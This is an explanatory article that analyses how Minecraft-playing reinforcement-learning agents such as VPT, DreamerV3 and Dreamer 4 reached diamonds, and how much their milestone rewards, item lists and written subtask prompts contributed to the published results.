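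Jucys and colleagues tested how strictly the agent follows this order. They gave it an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The reward for mining the ore was about 20 times the reward for a log. The agent went for the tree on the first attempt and the ore on the second. In another test, the agent started with enough logs for a crafting table. It usually used them, but on the first try it dropped them and went to find a tree. It did not do this again for more than 500 episodes.

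The researchers present these tests as anecdotes, and two attempts are weak evidence. Still, the results fit an agent that has learned a sequence of activities better than one that has learned what each item is for. An agent that always starts with nothing never needs to learn that it can skip gathering wood when it already has an iron pickaxe. The agent also has a memory of only about six seconds, so it must work out its place in the sequence mostly from what is on the screen.

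### What the comparisons isolate

Two of the comparisons hold the item rewards fixed and change how much the agent learned from people. A randomly initialized agent earned almost no reward, while agents pretrained on human video reached iron or diamonds. Without the penalty that kept it close to human play during training, a pretrained agent got only as far as the crafting table. Given VPT's learning algorithm and difficult controls, human data was therefore necessary for this result, and it had to keep influencing the agent after reinforcement learning began.

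The evidence about the rewards is less direct. The agent trained only by imitation got no further than stone tools, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning with item rewards reached diamonds. But the reinforcement learning agent also had 27 years of practice that the imitation agent did not. The researchers report no run in which the same pretrained agent got the same amount of practice with a reward for diamonds or diamond pickaxes alone. Such a run would be needed to separate the effect of the item list from the effect of the practice.

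| | No reward | Reward for the final goal only | Reward for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | not reported | not reported | occasional sticks |
| Start from human video | crafting table or stone tools | not reported | diamond in almost 20% of episodes |

They probably didn't try it because the early-game model would almost never have found a diamond. The model seldom made a crafting table, and eight steps of the usual twelve-item list remain after that. Even if it had always made a table and then had a one-in-ten chance of taking each further step, it would have found one diamond in 100 million episodes, about 70 times as many as VPT's agent played.

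The house-building model would have had a better chance because it could already make stone tools, which leaves five steps. With the same generous odds, it would find about 14 diamonds in 1.4 million episodes. It's doubtful that an agent could learn anything from 14 rewards spread over 27 years of play, but failure is less certain than it is for a random start.

*Auto MC-Reward* (2023) reports a similar result from a much smaller experiment, in which an agent had to find a tree on a nearly treeless plain. An agent trained by imitation succeeded in 2.5% of attempts. Reinforcement learning reached 4.3% with a reward only for success, and 73.4% with a reward designed by a language model that also rewarded the agent for getting closer to the tree. The parallel is loose because the task is a single search rather than a chain of twelve items, but the result does show that a policy learned from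 people can still need extra rewards when success is rare.

Rewarding some number of items between one and fifteen might also have been enough. The early-game model could already make the first four items on the list without any reward, and the final agent seems to have had little use for its coal and torches, but none of the reported runs left an item off the list. In preliminary runs, Baker and colleagues gave every item the same total reward. An agent trained this way was beginning to smelt iron, so the larger rewards for later items may not have been essential up to that point, though those runs also used a different learning rate and a stronger penalty.

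## What did DreamerV3 learn from scratch, and what was it given?

VPT needed human video and a list of items to reach a diamond. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Toronto first described in January 2023, used no human video, and its agents started from random weights and learned only from their own play. The researchers kept the item list, in the form of MineRL's twelve rewards, and gave the same rewards to three other learning algorithms. None of the three found a diamond, so the list alone can't explain DreamerV3's success. How DreamerV3 would have done without the list is unknown, because the researchers reported no such run.

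### Practising inside a learned model

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the work, describes three neural networks that train at the same time.

The *world model* compresses each screen image and the agent's inventory into a short code. It learns to predict the next code from the current one and the agent's action. It also uses the code to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the original image. Reconstruction lets the network learn from every step, including the thousands on which the agent receives no reward.

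The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates the return from any given situation. The actor learns only from imagined play. A program picks a moment from the agent's stored experience, and the actor plays on from there inside the world model for 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of Minecraft. That is long enough to turn a log into planks but not to walk to the next tree. For anything later, the actor depends on the critic. The return at each imagined step is

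R = r + γc × [0.05 × V(next) + 0.95 × R(next)]

where r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and V is the critic's estimate. At the last imagined step, R is simply V.

When the agent is standing beside a furnace with iron ore in its inventory, the reward for smelting is less than 16 steps away, so the critic soon learns that this situation is worth nearly a point. An imagined sequence that ends with the agent reaching the furnace with the ore then gets credit for that estimate, even though the sequence contains no reward. With repeated training, the critic learns to assign value to earlier situations too, back to the tunnel where the agent found the ore.

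DreamerV3 trains on 32 stored steps for every new step in the game. If it starts an imagined sequence from each stored step, it generates about 500 imagined steps for each real one. Over a full run, that is some 50 billion imagined steps, three times the number of real frames in VPT's reinforcement learning. An agent that smelts its first ingot by luck can therefore practise in imagination from stored steps near that moment many times before it smelts another.

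The agent also has to keep trying different things while it earns very little. Its training objective includes a small bonus for unpredictable actions, and the difficulty lies in balancing this bonus against the returns. Many algorithms rescale their learning signal by its typical spread. When rewards are rare, almost all returns are close to zero and differ mainly through errors in the critic's estimates, so rescaling magnifies the errors until they outweigh the bonus and the agent stops exploring. DreamerV3 divides returns by

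max(1, S)

where S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. This *return normalisation* shrinks large returns and leaves small ones as they are.

The actor also picks an action uniformly at random 1% of the time, so over a full-length episode it tries each of its 25 actions, including the command to smelt iron, at least 14 times on average. The objective has no bonus for new places or new items, so the algorithm itself does not favour iron over flowers.

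Hafner and colleagues removed parts of DreamerV3 one at a time, on 14 tasks from several benchmarks, to see which mattered. Return normalisation was among the most important techniques, though the way they balanced the world model's objectives mattered more. Performance depended mostly on reconstructing the inputs and much less on letting rewards shape the world model. An algorithm that learns this way can learn a good deal about a game between rewards.

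### Twelve points and a record of past items

In each episode, the agent gets +1 the first time it obtains each of the twelve items, −0.01 for each heart of health it loses and +0.01 for each heart it recovers. Every other step gives zero. PyPI's page for the released environment applies the 0.01 to each health *point*, and a heart is two points. The difference hardly matters, because a player starts with a full ten hearts and can't recover more than it has lost. Over an episode, the health term can therefore reduce the total reward by at most 0.1 if it is counted per heart, or 0.2 if per point. Hafner and colleagues say they didn't investigate whether the health term helped.

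Unlike VPT's rewards, DreamerV3's reward gives no hint of how many of each item to collect, so the agent has to discover that one log isn't enough. In the 2023 preprint, Hafner and colleagues report that the agents learned to collect several copies of an item where they needed them, and made fewer surplus items later in training.

The reward doesn't specify the order of the items either, but the game largely enforces one. An agent can't mine iron ore before it has a stone pickaxe, so the next point it can earn is nearly always for the next item in the tech tree. The list mainly saves the agent from working out which items are worth pursuing. Across 40 runs in the preprint, the agents obtained 116 kinds of item. At least 104 of those earned no reward, and without the list an agent would have had no reason to value an iron ingot above any of them.

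The agent also sees a vector listing the most of each item it has held at any time in the episode. Hafner and colleagues included it "to tell the agent which milestones it has achieved", which the current inventory doesn't always show. Once the agent has turned its planks into a crafting table, for example, its inventory no longer shows that it made planks, but making more brings no reward. To predict rewards without the vector, the world model would have to remember events from up to half an hour earlier, but it trains on sequences of only 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds. With the vector, it only has to learn that a point arrives when the entry for one of twelve items rises from zero. The vector covers all of the nearly 400 kinds of item, so the agent still has to learn from the rewards which twelve matter.

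The researchers also corrected a fault in MineRL's version of the task, which ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. The diamond sometimes fell on the ground instead of going straight into the inventory, so many successful agents lost their final reward. In DreamerV3's version, the episode continues until the agent dies or reaches 36,000 steps.

### What a distant diamond is worth

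Researchers often summarise a discount factor by its horizon, 1/(1 − γ). For DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, this is 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. The table shows what share of a reward's value remains at various distances, for this γ and two larger ones.

| Distance to the reward | γ = 0.997 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 steps (17 seconds) | 37% | 72% | 97% |
| 1,000 steps (50 seconds) | 5% | 37% | 90% |
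| 6,000 steps (5 minutes) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.2% | 55% |
| 24,000 steps (20 minutes) | 5 × 10⁻³² | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9% |

If an agent will need 20 minutes to get a diamond, the diamond's one point has a discounted value of about 5 × 10⁻³² at the start of the episode. A neural network can't learn from a number that small, although an agent with perfect arithmetic would still prefer it to nothing. The penalty for losing a single heart at the start is about 2 × 10²⁹ times as large. Passing value backwards through the critic can't fix this, because even a perfectly accurate critic would compute the same number.

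The agent must therefore learn mainly from the nearer rewards. The reward for a log 200 steps away keeps 55% of its value, which is enough to make an agent walk to a tree. Once the agent has the log, planks are a few steps away, and each item it collects brings the next one on the list closer.

The exception is the search for a diamond after making the iron pickaxe, which often takes people more than 10,000 actions. Over 10,000 actions, DreamerV3's discount reduces a reward to about one part in 10¹³ of its value. The agent's search is probably shorter, because it breaks blocks faster than a human player, but the diamond reward can still guide it only when it is already fairly close to a diamond.

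By this arithmetic, DreamerV3 could hardly have learned to cut down trees for the sake of a diamond with the discount factor it used, but that doesn't mean every agent needs milestones. With γ = 0.9999, the diamond would keep 9% of its value over the same 20 minutes, and discounting would no longer be the main obstacle. The agent would still have to find some diamonds before it could learn from them, and the critic would have to predict accurately over a much longer stretch of play. Hafner and colleagues don't report trying this in Minecraft.

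The researchers didn't choose 0.997 specifically for collecting diamonds, either. A commenter in *linkpost dreamerv3 a general rl architecture* (2023), a LessWrong discussion, wondered whether they had tried every value from 0.995 to 0.999. According to the preprint, they tuned DreamerV3's settings on simulated robots and Atari games, then used them in Minecraft without further adjustment.

### Every run, but one episode in 250

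Hafner and colleagues published two sets of Minecraft results under the name DreamerV3. The first is in the 2023 preprint. The second, from an April 2024 revision, provides the main results of the *Nature* paper.

| | 2023 preprint | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 10 |
| Steps per run | 100 million | 100 million |
| Runs that found a diamond | 24 | 10 |
| Episodes with a diamond | 50 across all runs | 0.4% at the end of training |
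| Stored steps trained on per new step | 16 | 32 |
| Computing time per run | 17 days on one V100 | 8.9 days on one A100 |

The improvement is unlikely to be luck. If each of the ten later runs had still had a 60% chance of finding a diamond, the chance of all ten succeeding would have been about 1 in 165. Between the two versions, the researchers doubled the amount of training on stored experience and changed the optimiser, the network architecture and how the critic learns. They don't say which change helped most in Minecraft.

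All ten DreamerV3 runs found a diamond, but the agents succeeded in only 0.4% of episodes. Both results are possible because a run of 100 million steps contains at least 2,778 episodes. Even if the chance of a diamond were only 0.1% in each episode, a run would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. The share of successful runs therefore shows that the agents could discover diamonds, while the *episode success rate* measures how reliably they could get them.

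By the second measure, DreamerV3 still had much room to improve. It found a diamond in one episode out of 250, so it may need up to 125 hours of play for each one. VPT's agent found a diamond in almost 20% of its episodes, which were a third as long, and it used the native interface. But it had also learned from human video, and its reinforcement learning used 168 times as many frames as DreamerV3's.

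The preprint's agents did even worse, collecting all twelve items in 50 of at least 111,000 episodes, or fewer than one in 2,000. The best run succeeded six times. These counts exclude the rare cases in which an agent found a diamond by breaking a village chest, because it had usually skipped other items on the list.

The comparison with other algorithms is the best evidence of what the milestone rewards could achieve by themselves. Hafner and colleagues used the same rewards to train PPO, the method behind WinOrGoHome's competition entry, and two other established algorithms, IMPALA and Rainbow. The average returns after 100 million steps were as follows.

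| Algorithm | Average return, out of 12 | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | in every run |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | never |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | never |
| PPO | 5.1 | never |

Since each item is worth one point, the return is roughly the number of different items the agent obtained per episode. Standard algorithms trained with milestone rewards averaged five to seven items and obtained an iron pickaxe in some episodes. DreamerV3 averaged at least two more items and was the only algorithm to obtain a diamond.

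The comparison is fair to the older algorithms in that the researchers tuned them, left DreamerV3 at its default settings, and gave PPO the same discount factor. But giving every algorithm the same amount of play favours DreamerV3, which does far more computing per step. The researchers report that PPO runs about ten times as fast, unless the speed of the game limits it. With nine days on the same hardware, PPO might have played several times as much, and the paper doesn't show how well it would have done.

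PPO's low score may also be partly due to how it rescales its learning signal. According to Hafner and colleagues, its form of rescaling can magnify noise and stall exploration when rewards are rare. If that happened here, rewards were rare enough for the choice of algorithm to matter, even though the agent could earn up to twelve per episode.

### Days of play and days of computing

News coverage gave a different figure for how long this took. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story, reported that the agent needs about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, and attributed the figure to Hafner. eWeek's *AI Cracks Minecraft's Toughest Challenge Without Help From Humans* repeated it.

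A full training run takes nine days on one graphics processor. The agent plays 64 copies of the game at once and accumulates 100 million steps, which amount to 58 days of play at the game's speed of 20 steps per second. The *Nature* paper gives the same number of steps as "about 100 days of in-game time", which doesn't match that speed.

The figure of 17 days has also caused confusion, because it describes two different things. In the preprint's runs, the earliest diamond came after 29.3 million steps. Hafner and colleagues correctly convert this to 17 days of play on the project page, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. A full run in the preprint also took 17 days of computing on an older processor, which is the figure given in The Decoder's *Deepmind's "DreamerV3" collects Minecraft diamonds without human data*.

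| | Days of play | Days of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest diamond, 2023 preprint | 17 | about 5 |
| Median first diamond, 2023 preprint | 42 | about 13 |
| Full run, 2023 preprint | 58 | 17 |
| Full run, 2024 revision | 58 | 9 |

The computing times in the first two rows assume that training ran at a steady pace. Play time is the fair comparison with a human, who takes about 20 minutes. By that measure, even the run that found a diamond soonest took more than a thousand times as long.

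### How the claim changed

In the 2023 preprint, Hafner and colleagues called DreamerV3 the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula" and said that it solved a long-standing challenge. Near the end, they listed two limitations. The agent collected diamonds only sometimes, while human experts can typically collect them in any world, and the researchers had sped up block breaking to make learning possible. The 2024 revision kept the claim and described the 0.4% success rate as "leaving a challenge for future research". In *Nature*, the researchers added "to our knowledge" to the claim.

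The description of earlier work also changed. The preprint said that previous approaches had resorted to human data and "manually-crafted curricula". The later versions refer to "adaptive curricula", citing Kanitscheider and colleagues. This is more accurate, since their program used the agent's own success rates to choose what it practised.

DreamerV3 can claim to be the first only if agents trained with a curriculum are excluded, because Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent used one and also learned to obtain a few diamond items without human play. The *Nature* paper's abstract includes this condition with the words "or curricula", but its introduction and conclusion omit them and describe DreamerV3 as the first to collect diamonds "from scratch".

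The preprint also understated the performance of VPT, its main rival, by reporting a 2.5% success rate for diamonds. That was VPT's rate for diamond *pickaxes*, and the later versions omit the percentage.

Each of the phrases in the claim is defensible, though each also leaves something out.

| Phrase | What it correctly describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "from scratch" | The networks start with random weights. | The item list was there from the first step. |
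| "without human data" | The agent sees no recordings or videos of people playing. | People who knew the game chose the twelve items. |
| "without curricula" | Every episode sets the same task, from an empty inventory. | The rewards lead from easy items to hard ones. |
| "sparse rewards" | The agent earns at most twelve item rewards in 36,000 steps. | Eleven of them mark the route to the twelfth. |
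| "out of the box" | The algorithm has the same settings as in its other tasks. | The researchers adapted the game's controls to this task. |

The phrase about curricula is the most likely to mislead. DreamerV3 has no curriculum in the usual sense of a series of training tasks that get harder, but its milestone rewards serve part of the same purpose.

### Did the rewards teach the agent?

*Nature*'s news story went further than the paper, stating in its headline that the program had found diamonds "without being taught". On 4 April 2025, the user suddenlybananas shared the story on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers (*DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught*). Readers objected to the headline, and Hafner joined the argument.

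A commenter called 827a argued that by writing a reward for each step towards a diamond, "you are teaching the AI how to do it". 827a called the claim about human data and curricula academic malpractice, though less serious because the paper discloses the rewards. Another commenter, toxik, wrote that work like this is "99.9% about engineering the environment and rewards". A third, ks1723, responded to Hafner's remark in the news story that such a system can improve without a human telling it "exactly what to do". ks1723 considered the word "exactly" crucial, because the reward function implicitly specifies what to do.

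Hafner was replying in part to a reader who mistakenly believed that the agent had watched a video explaining how to find diamonds. He answered that it had no videos or text from the internet, only a point for each of twelve items, "so there is a lot it needs to discover by itself". When another reader was surprised that this was enough, Hafner agreed that it was surprising and gave some of the credit to using the world model to imagine many scenarios in parallel.

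The 99.9% figure is inconsistent with the other algorithms' results. PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow had the same rewards, and none of them found a diamond. But their results do support a milder version of the complaint. With these rewards and controls, IMPALA, a 2018 algorithm with no world model, could still get through much of the route, averaging seven of the twelve items.

827a's point is harder to answer because it depends on what counts as teaching. The agent was rewarded for planks only after making them, and it learned by trial and error how to get each item and how many it needed. But because planks earned their own reward, it never had to learn that they have anything to do with diamonds. Hafner establishes in his replies that the agent had no outside data, which nobody who had read the paper disputed. He doesn't address how far it would have got with a reward only for the diamond.

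Some readers defended the rewards by comparing the agent with people. The commenter wongarsu said that humans also get rewarded for these steps when they learn the game. FrustratedMonky recalled that in an early version of Minecraft nobody knew how to make a pickaxe, and that players took the program's code apart and posted guides. As this story illustrates, people don't usually work out the tech tree alone. If human players went to that much trouble to get a list of steps, the agent's list was probably more than a minor help.

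A reader called itchyjunk asked why the agent wouldn't stop at an iron pickaxe, since diamonds are found in dangerous places and the agent loses everything it carries when it dies. Hafner replied that death resets the game to a new world and that the agent can earn the point for an iron pickaxe only once per world. It learned to stay alive quite well, though lava and monsters still sometimes killed it. The agent also keeps the item points it has already earned when it dies.

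The milestone dispute doesn't affect the paper's broader claim, that one algorithm with fixed settings performs well on more than 150 tasks. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard computer scientist who wasn't an author, told Scientific American that this was what the paper was about and called the results fantastic. Hafner said in the same article that the team had built the algorithm without Minecraft in mind and tested it on diamond collecting as an afterthought.

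The Hacker News thread also discussed where such rewards would come from outside a game. YeGoblynQueenne argued that games have clear objectives and obvious rewards, but the real world mostly doesn't. In reply, Hafner suggested showing recent images to a model that handles both pictures and text, and asking it whether the agent has accomplished a task described in words. Another option was to label videos with the tasks completed in them and train a reward model on the labels. Either method could replace the program that checks the inventory for a new item. Someone would still have to choose the tasks, and for DreamerV3, MineRL's organisers had already chosen them in 2019.

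## How much of Dreamer 4's result came from its written list of subtasks?

In September 2025, Danijar Hafner, first author of the DreamerV3 papers, and his Google DeepMind colleagues Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap described Dreamer 4, an agent that found diamonds without having practised in the game. It learned from recordings of people playing through the native interface, and from practice inside a world model trained on those recordings. Its designers replaced DreamerV3's point for each item with a written list of subtasks, and throughout each test episode a program told the agent which subtask to work on.

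*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* includes two pairs of simpler agents, and in each pair only one agent had the subtask list. The better of the two agents with the list made an iron pickaxe in 169 out of 1,000 episodes, while neither agent without it did so in more than one.

### Learning without playing

The recordings came from the contractors OpenAI hired for VPT. They contain 2,541 hours of video, along with the players' keypresses and mouse movements and a log of events such as mining or crafting an item. Learning from a fixed set of data is called *offline* learning. It suits robots because experimenting with a half-trained policy on them can be slow or dangerous.

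Training had three phases:

1. **World model.** A network with two billion parameters learned to predict the next frame of video from the player's actions and up to 9.6 seconds of earlier play.
2. **Cloning.** The researchers added an input that names the current task. They trained the network to predict what the player did next and what reward the player's actions earned on that task.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from moments in the recordings, the agent played on inside the world model, which also predicted its rewards. The researchers penalised the policy for drifting away from the cloned one, much as VPT's designers had.

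The world model was accurate enough for a person to play in. A human player completed 14 of 16 test tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The world model's main weaknesses were a short memory and inventory items that sometimes blurred or changed.

### Where the list comes in

Dreamer 4's list has twenty tasks. Thirteen are to obtain items, the usual twelve plus coal. The other seven are to place a crafting table, place a furnace, open each of these, and use each of the three pickaxes. The researchers found examples of each task in the event logs and gave a yes-or-no reward for completing it.

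These rewards are infrequent, and within each task the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for steps such as walking towards a tree. But the agent never had to learn the whole route from a single reward at the end, because the designers had already divided it into tasks, each with its own reward.

Dreamer 4 also didn't need hand-chosen point values like MineRL's. Its learning method uses only whether an imagined attempt went better or worse than the agent's own estimate, not by how much, so a task with large rewards can't crowd out the others.

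The list also determined which gameplay the agent imitated. Half of the training data showed players completing one of the twenty tasks, and the policy imitated only those clips. The world model learned video prediction from the other half, an unselected sample, because a model trained only on successes might have predicted success too often.

At test time, the agent followed a fixed sequence of 25 prompts. The first fourteen cover the wooden and stone pickaxes.

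| Towards a wooden pickaxe | Towards a stone pickaxe |
|---|---|
| Mine logs: 10 | Mine cobblestone: 3 |
| Make planks: 20 | Make planks: 4 |
| Make a crafting table: 1 | Make a crafting table: 1 |
| Place the table: 1 | Place the table: 1 |
| Make sticks: 4 | Make sticks: 4 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe: 1 | Make a stone pickaxe: 1 |
| Use the pickaxe: 1 | Use the pickaxe: 1 |

The agent then has to mine three iron ore and eight cobblestone, make and place another table, make a furnace, smelt three ingots, and make and use an iron pickaxe. The last prompt, to mine diamonds, has no limit.

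### A plan as well as an order

Dreamer 4's list of subtasks contains more information than the twelve milestone rewards. DreamerV3 had to learn that one log wasn't enough, but the list specifies ten. It also specifies the exact quantities of cobblestone and iron that the recipes require.

The list specifies more wood than the crafting requires. Three crafting tables, three batches of sticks and a wooden pickaxe use 21 planks, or six logs. The list includes 28 planks, which leaves seven planks and three logs to spare. The agent can burn these as furnace fuel, which the list has no prompt for.

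Making three tables also avoids the problem VPT's agent had with tables left behind on the surface. Dreamer 4's designers had the agent gather extra wood at the beginning and build a new table at each stage. This uses a few planks, but the agent doesn't have to carry the old table or find its way back to it.

The agent still had to work out a lot that wasn't in the prompts, such as where the trees were and how to drag planks into the right squares of a menu. It also had no prompt for placing the furnace, so it had to do that as part of smelting.

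### How the sequence advances

Each count is presumably the number of items or actions the agent must complete before the next prompt appears. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap don't explain how a program decides that the agent has reached the count. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* describes a similar agent, for which the MIT researchers had to design their own rule because this explanation was missing.

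A program could count events reported by the game, or it could use the reward predictions that Dreamer 4 learned from the recordings. The inventory alone wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show whether the agent has used its new pickaxe.

The source of the signal to change prompts matters because the change gives the agent information. When the prompt changes from logs to planks, the agent learns that it has collected enough wood, though it can remember only the last 9.6 seconds of play. If the signal came from the game, the agent received information about its progress that its screen images might not show. If the signal came from the agent's own reward predictions, the agent was tracking its own progress and needed the designers only for the order and counts of the subtasks.

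### The same agents with and without prompts

The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. The *plain clone* started from random weights when it learned to imitate the selected clips, while the *world-model clone* started from the trained world model. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. The last column shows the full Dreamer 4 agent, which is the prompted world-model clone after reinforcement learning.

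| Item | Plain clone, no prompts | Plain clone, prompts | World-model clone, no prompts | World-model clone, prompts | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 71.4 | 97.3 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 33.8 | 86.5 | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 8.8 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 3.6 | 26.5 | 22.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 4.0 | 16.2 | 28.0 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
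| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Prompts greatly increased both clones' success rates, and the increases were proportionally larger for items further along the tech tree. For the world-model clone, prompts raised the rate from 38.4% to 89.4% for stone pickaxes, from 1.2% to 27.8% for ingots, and from 0.1% to 16.9% for iron pickaxes.

But prompts weren't enough by themselves. The plain clone had the same list and made an iron pickaxe in only six episodes. The world-model agent made one in a single episode without the list and in 169 with it. An agent that is more reliable at every step benefits more from being told the next step, so it makes little sense to credit a fixed share of the iron pickaxes to either the list or the world model.

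For every item except the furnace, adding prompts to the plain clone helped more than starting it from the world model. The unprompted world-model clone made a furnace in 28.0% of episodes, compared with 16.2% for the prompted plain clone.

The order of the list probably explains much of this. Like ForgER's list, Dreamer 4's puts the furnace after the iron ore, which lowers the furnace count without necessarily making a diamond less likely. Both prompted clones obtained iron ore more often than furnaces, while both unprompted clones obtained furnaces more often. Prompting still increased each clone's furnace count, but by less than its stone pickaxe count. The world-model clone made 73 furnaces for every 100 stone pickaxes without prompts and 57 with them.

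### Why prompts helped even with the first log

Prompts also made the agents faster. In successful episodes, the world-model clone took an average of 5.4 minutes to get its first log without prompts and 1.2 minutes with them. The plain clone took 11.9 minutes without prompts and 1.8 minutes with them.

Knowledge of the tech tree can't explain this, since logs are the first item and require no others. Like VPT's cloned policies, the unprompted clones had no goal and might mine, craft or look for a tree, as players did in the selected clips. A prompt for logs specifies which of these activities the agent should copy.

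Something similar may have happened with smelting, where prompts helped most. The unprompted world-model clone produced an ingot in only about five of every 100 episodes in which it found iron ore, compared with 44 for the prompted clone. Players who have just found ore often keep mining, and a clone without a goal may copy this instead of stopping to build a furnace.

The comparison therefore combines the benefit of knowing that the goal is a diamond with the benefit of knowing the steps that lead there. One way to separate them would be to give the task-trained agent a single prompt, to mine diamonds, for the whole episode, but the researchers report no such test.

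Dreamer 4 would probably have failed if it had started with an empty inventory and been given only the prompt to mine a diamond. Its training sequences were at most 256 frames long, or 12.8 seconds, so the clips for that task show players who have almost reached a diamond, usually with an iron pickaxe in hand. The agent would never have seen that prompt paired with an empty inventory. Such a failure would show that this agent hadn't learned the route from the recordings, but it wouldn't rule out that another agent could.

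### What else changed between the agents

The unprompted agents also trained without the task input, so the published comparison measures the combined effect of training an agent to follow task labels and telling it which task to do.

Task labels may help even without a written sequence of subtasks. If half the players standing beside a crafting table are about to make a pickaxe and the other half to walk away, a behavioural clone trained without labels has to learn a mixture of the two, whereas labels let it learn each behaviour separately. The researchers could have isolated the value of the sequence by giving the task-trained agent its prompts in a random order, or by letting a second network choose them.

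The comparison misses one benefit of the list because both versions shared it. The unprompted plain clone had no task labels, but it imitated only clips in which a player completed one of the twenty tasks, so the designers' choice of tasks had already filtered out much of the wandering and decorating.

Choosing the clips may be part of the reason it did better than VPT's cloned policy, the closest comparison without prompts. It made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of episodes, while VPT's clone never made one. But it also learned from recorded actions rather than actions inferred from web video, and used a newer training method, so the result doesn't measure the effect of that choice alone.

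### What reinforcement learning added

Practice inside the world model made little difference to the early items, which the prompted clone already obtained almost every time, but it raised the share of episodes with an iron ingot from 27.8% to 39.5% and with an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. In successful episodes, the average time to an iron pickaxe also fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes (0.7%), after an average of 20.7 minutes. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 1.4%. The prompted clone found none, though it made 169 iron pickaxes, compared with Dreamer 4's 290. If every iron pickaxe had been equally likely to lead to a diamond, the chance that Dreamer 4 would find all seven would have been about 4%. Reinforcement learning therefore probably improved the search for diamonds too, but the evidence is weak.

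The 12-point gain in iron pickaxes can't be credited to the learning algorithm alone, because the agent practised the twenty tasks that the designers chose. The researchers report no results for the full agent without prompts, so it is unknown how much the list helped it collect diamonds.

A rough calculation suggests the list's contribution was large. If reinforcement learning had increased how often the unprompted clone made an iron pickaxe by the same factor, from 0.1% to about 0.17% of episodes, and one pickaxe in 41 had again led to a diamond, the agent would have found a diamond about once in 24,000 episodes. This estimate extrapolates from a single iron pickaxe, so the true figure could be very different.

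An agent without prompts would also have needed a different reward for its practice. A diamond-only reward would have given it almost nothing to learn from. With milestone rewards, it might have learned to choose the next item for itself, as DreamerV3 did, which might have made the written sequence unnecessary.

The researchers' main claim, that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds purely from offline data, doesn't depend on who supplied the order of the subtasks. Their statement that the result demonstrates "learning successful long-horizon strategies" is harder to accept. The agent learned to carry out the steps, including a search for diamonds that can last several minutes under one prompt, but people wrote the strategy that connects them. The project page for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes the diamond result and the agent's practice in imagination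 but doesn't mention the prompts.

### Attempts to replace the fixed list

The Dreamer 4 paper lists "automatically discovering goals to break up long tasks" as a direction for future work. The agents that came closest to Dreamer 4 in 2026 changed who or what chooses the next subtask, but still relied on people's knowledge of the subtask order.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (October 2026) introduces Mirror, in which a large video model generates 1.6 seconds of what a good player might do next and a smaller network infers the actions. The version trained only on human recordings found diamonds in 7 of 128 episodes (5.5%), nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate of 7 in 1,000.

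Mirror also has a list, with 16 subgoals, but doesn't follow it in a fixed order. Its hand-written planner checks the inventory every time the video model makes a new plan. An agent that dies and loses its tools therefore gets a prompt for logs again, rather than staying on the iron prompt as it would in a sequence that only moves forward.

This might account for some of Mirror's advantage, but the video model is also much larger than Dreamer 4's network, and the MIT researchers didn't test Mirror with the fixed sequence. They did find that the video model needed a separate planner to supply subgoals for the diamond task. On its own, it could handle some tasks lasting three to five minutes, but not an hour of play.

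*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose vision-language model to write the instructions. A controller based on DreamerV3 carries them out and learns to signal when each one is complete, which addresses the step that Dreamer 4's designers left unexplained. Another model described short segments of the controller's own play as instructions, so training the controller required no human recordings. The controller performed better with instructions than without them, including on ObtainDiamond.

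However, the controller also learned from the environment's rewards, which in ObtainDiamond include the milestones. Using a language model as the planner saves the designers from writing the list, but the order still comes from people, because the model has very likely read about the tech tree and doesn't have to discover it. Such models now know the game well enough to go far beyond diamonds. A single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 high-level Minecraft tools has killed the dragon at the end of the game, according to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026).

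The project *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* has reproduced Dreamer 4's training phases, but so far only on a task that needs no list of subtasks, swinging a ball into a cup.

The kind of test missing from Dreamer 4 has been done for robot arms. *PILOT* (2026) describes a robot that uses a world model to plan through a series of imagined scenes, each a subgoal of the task. The paper tests several versions on ten long tasks, with five starting positions for each.

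| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| World-model planning without subgoals | 0% |
| Planning with generated subgoals | 22% |
| A trained policy without planning or subgoals | 38% |
| Planning with generated subgoals and the trained policy | 60% |
| The same, with subgoals taken from an expert's recording | 88% |

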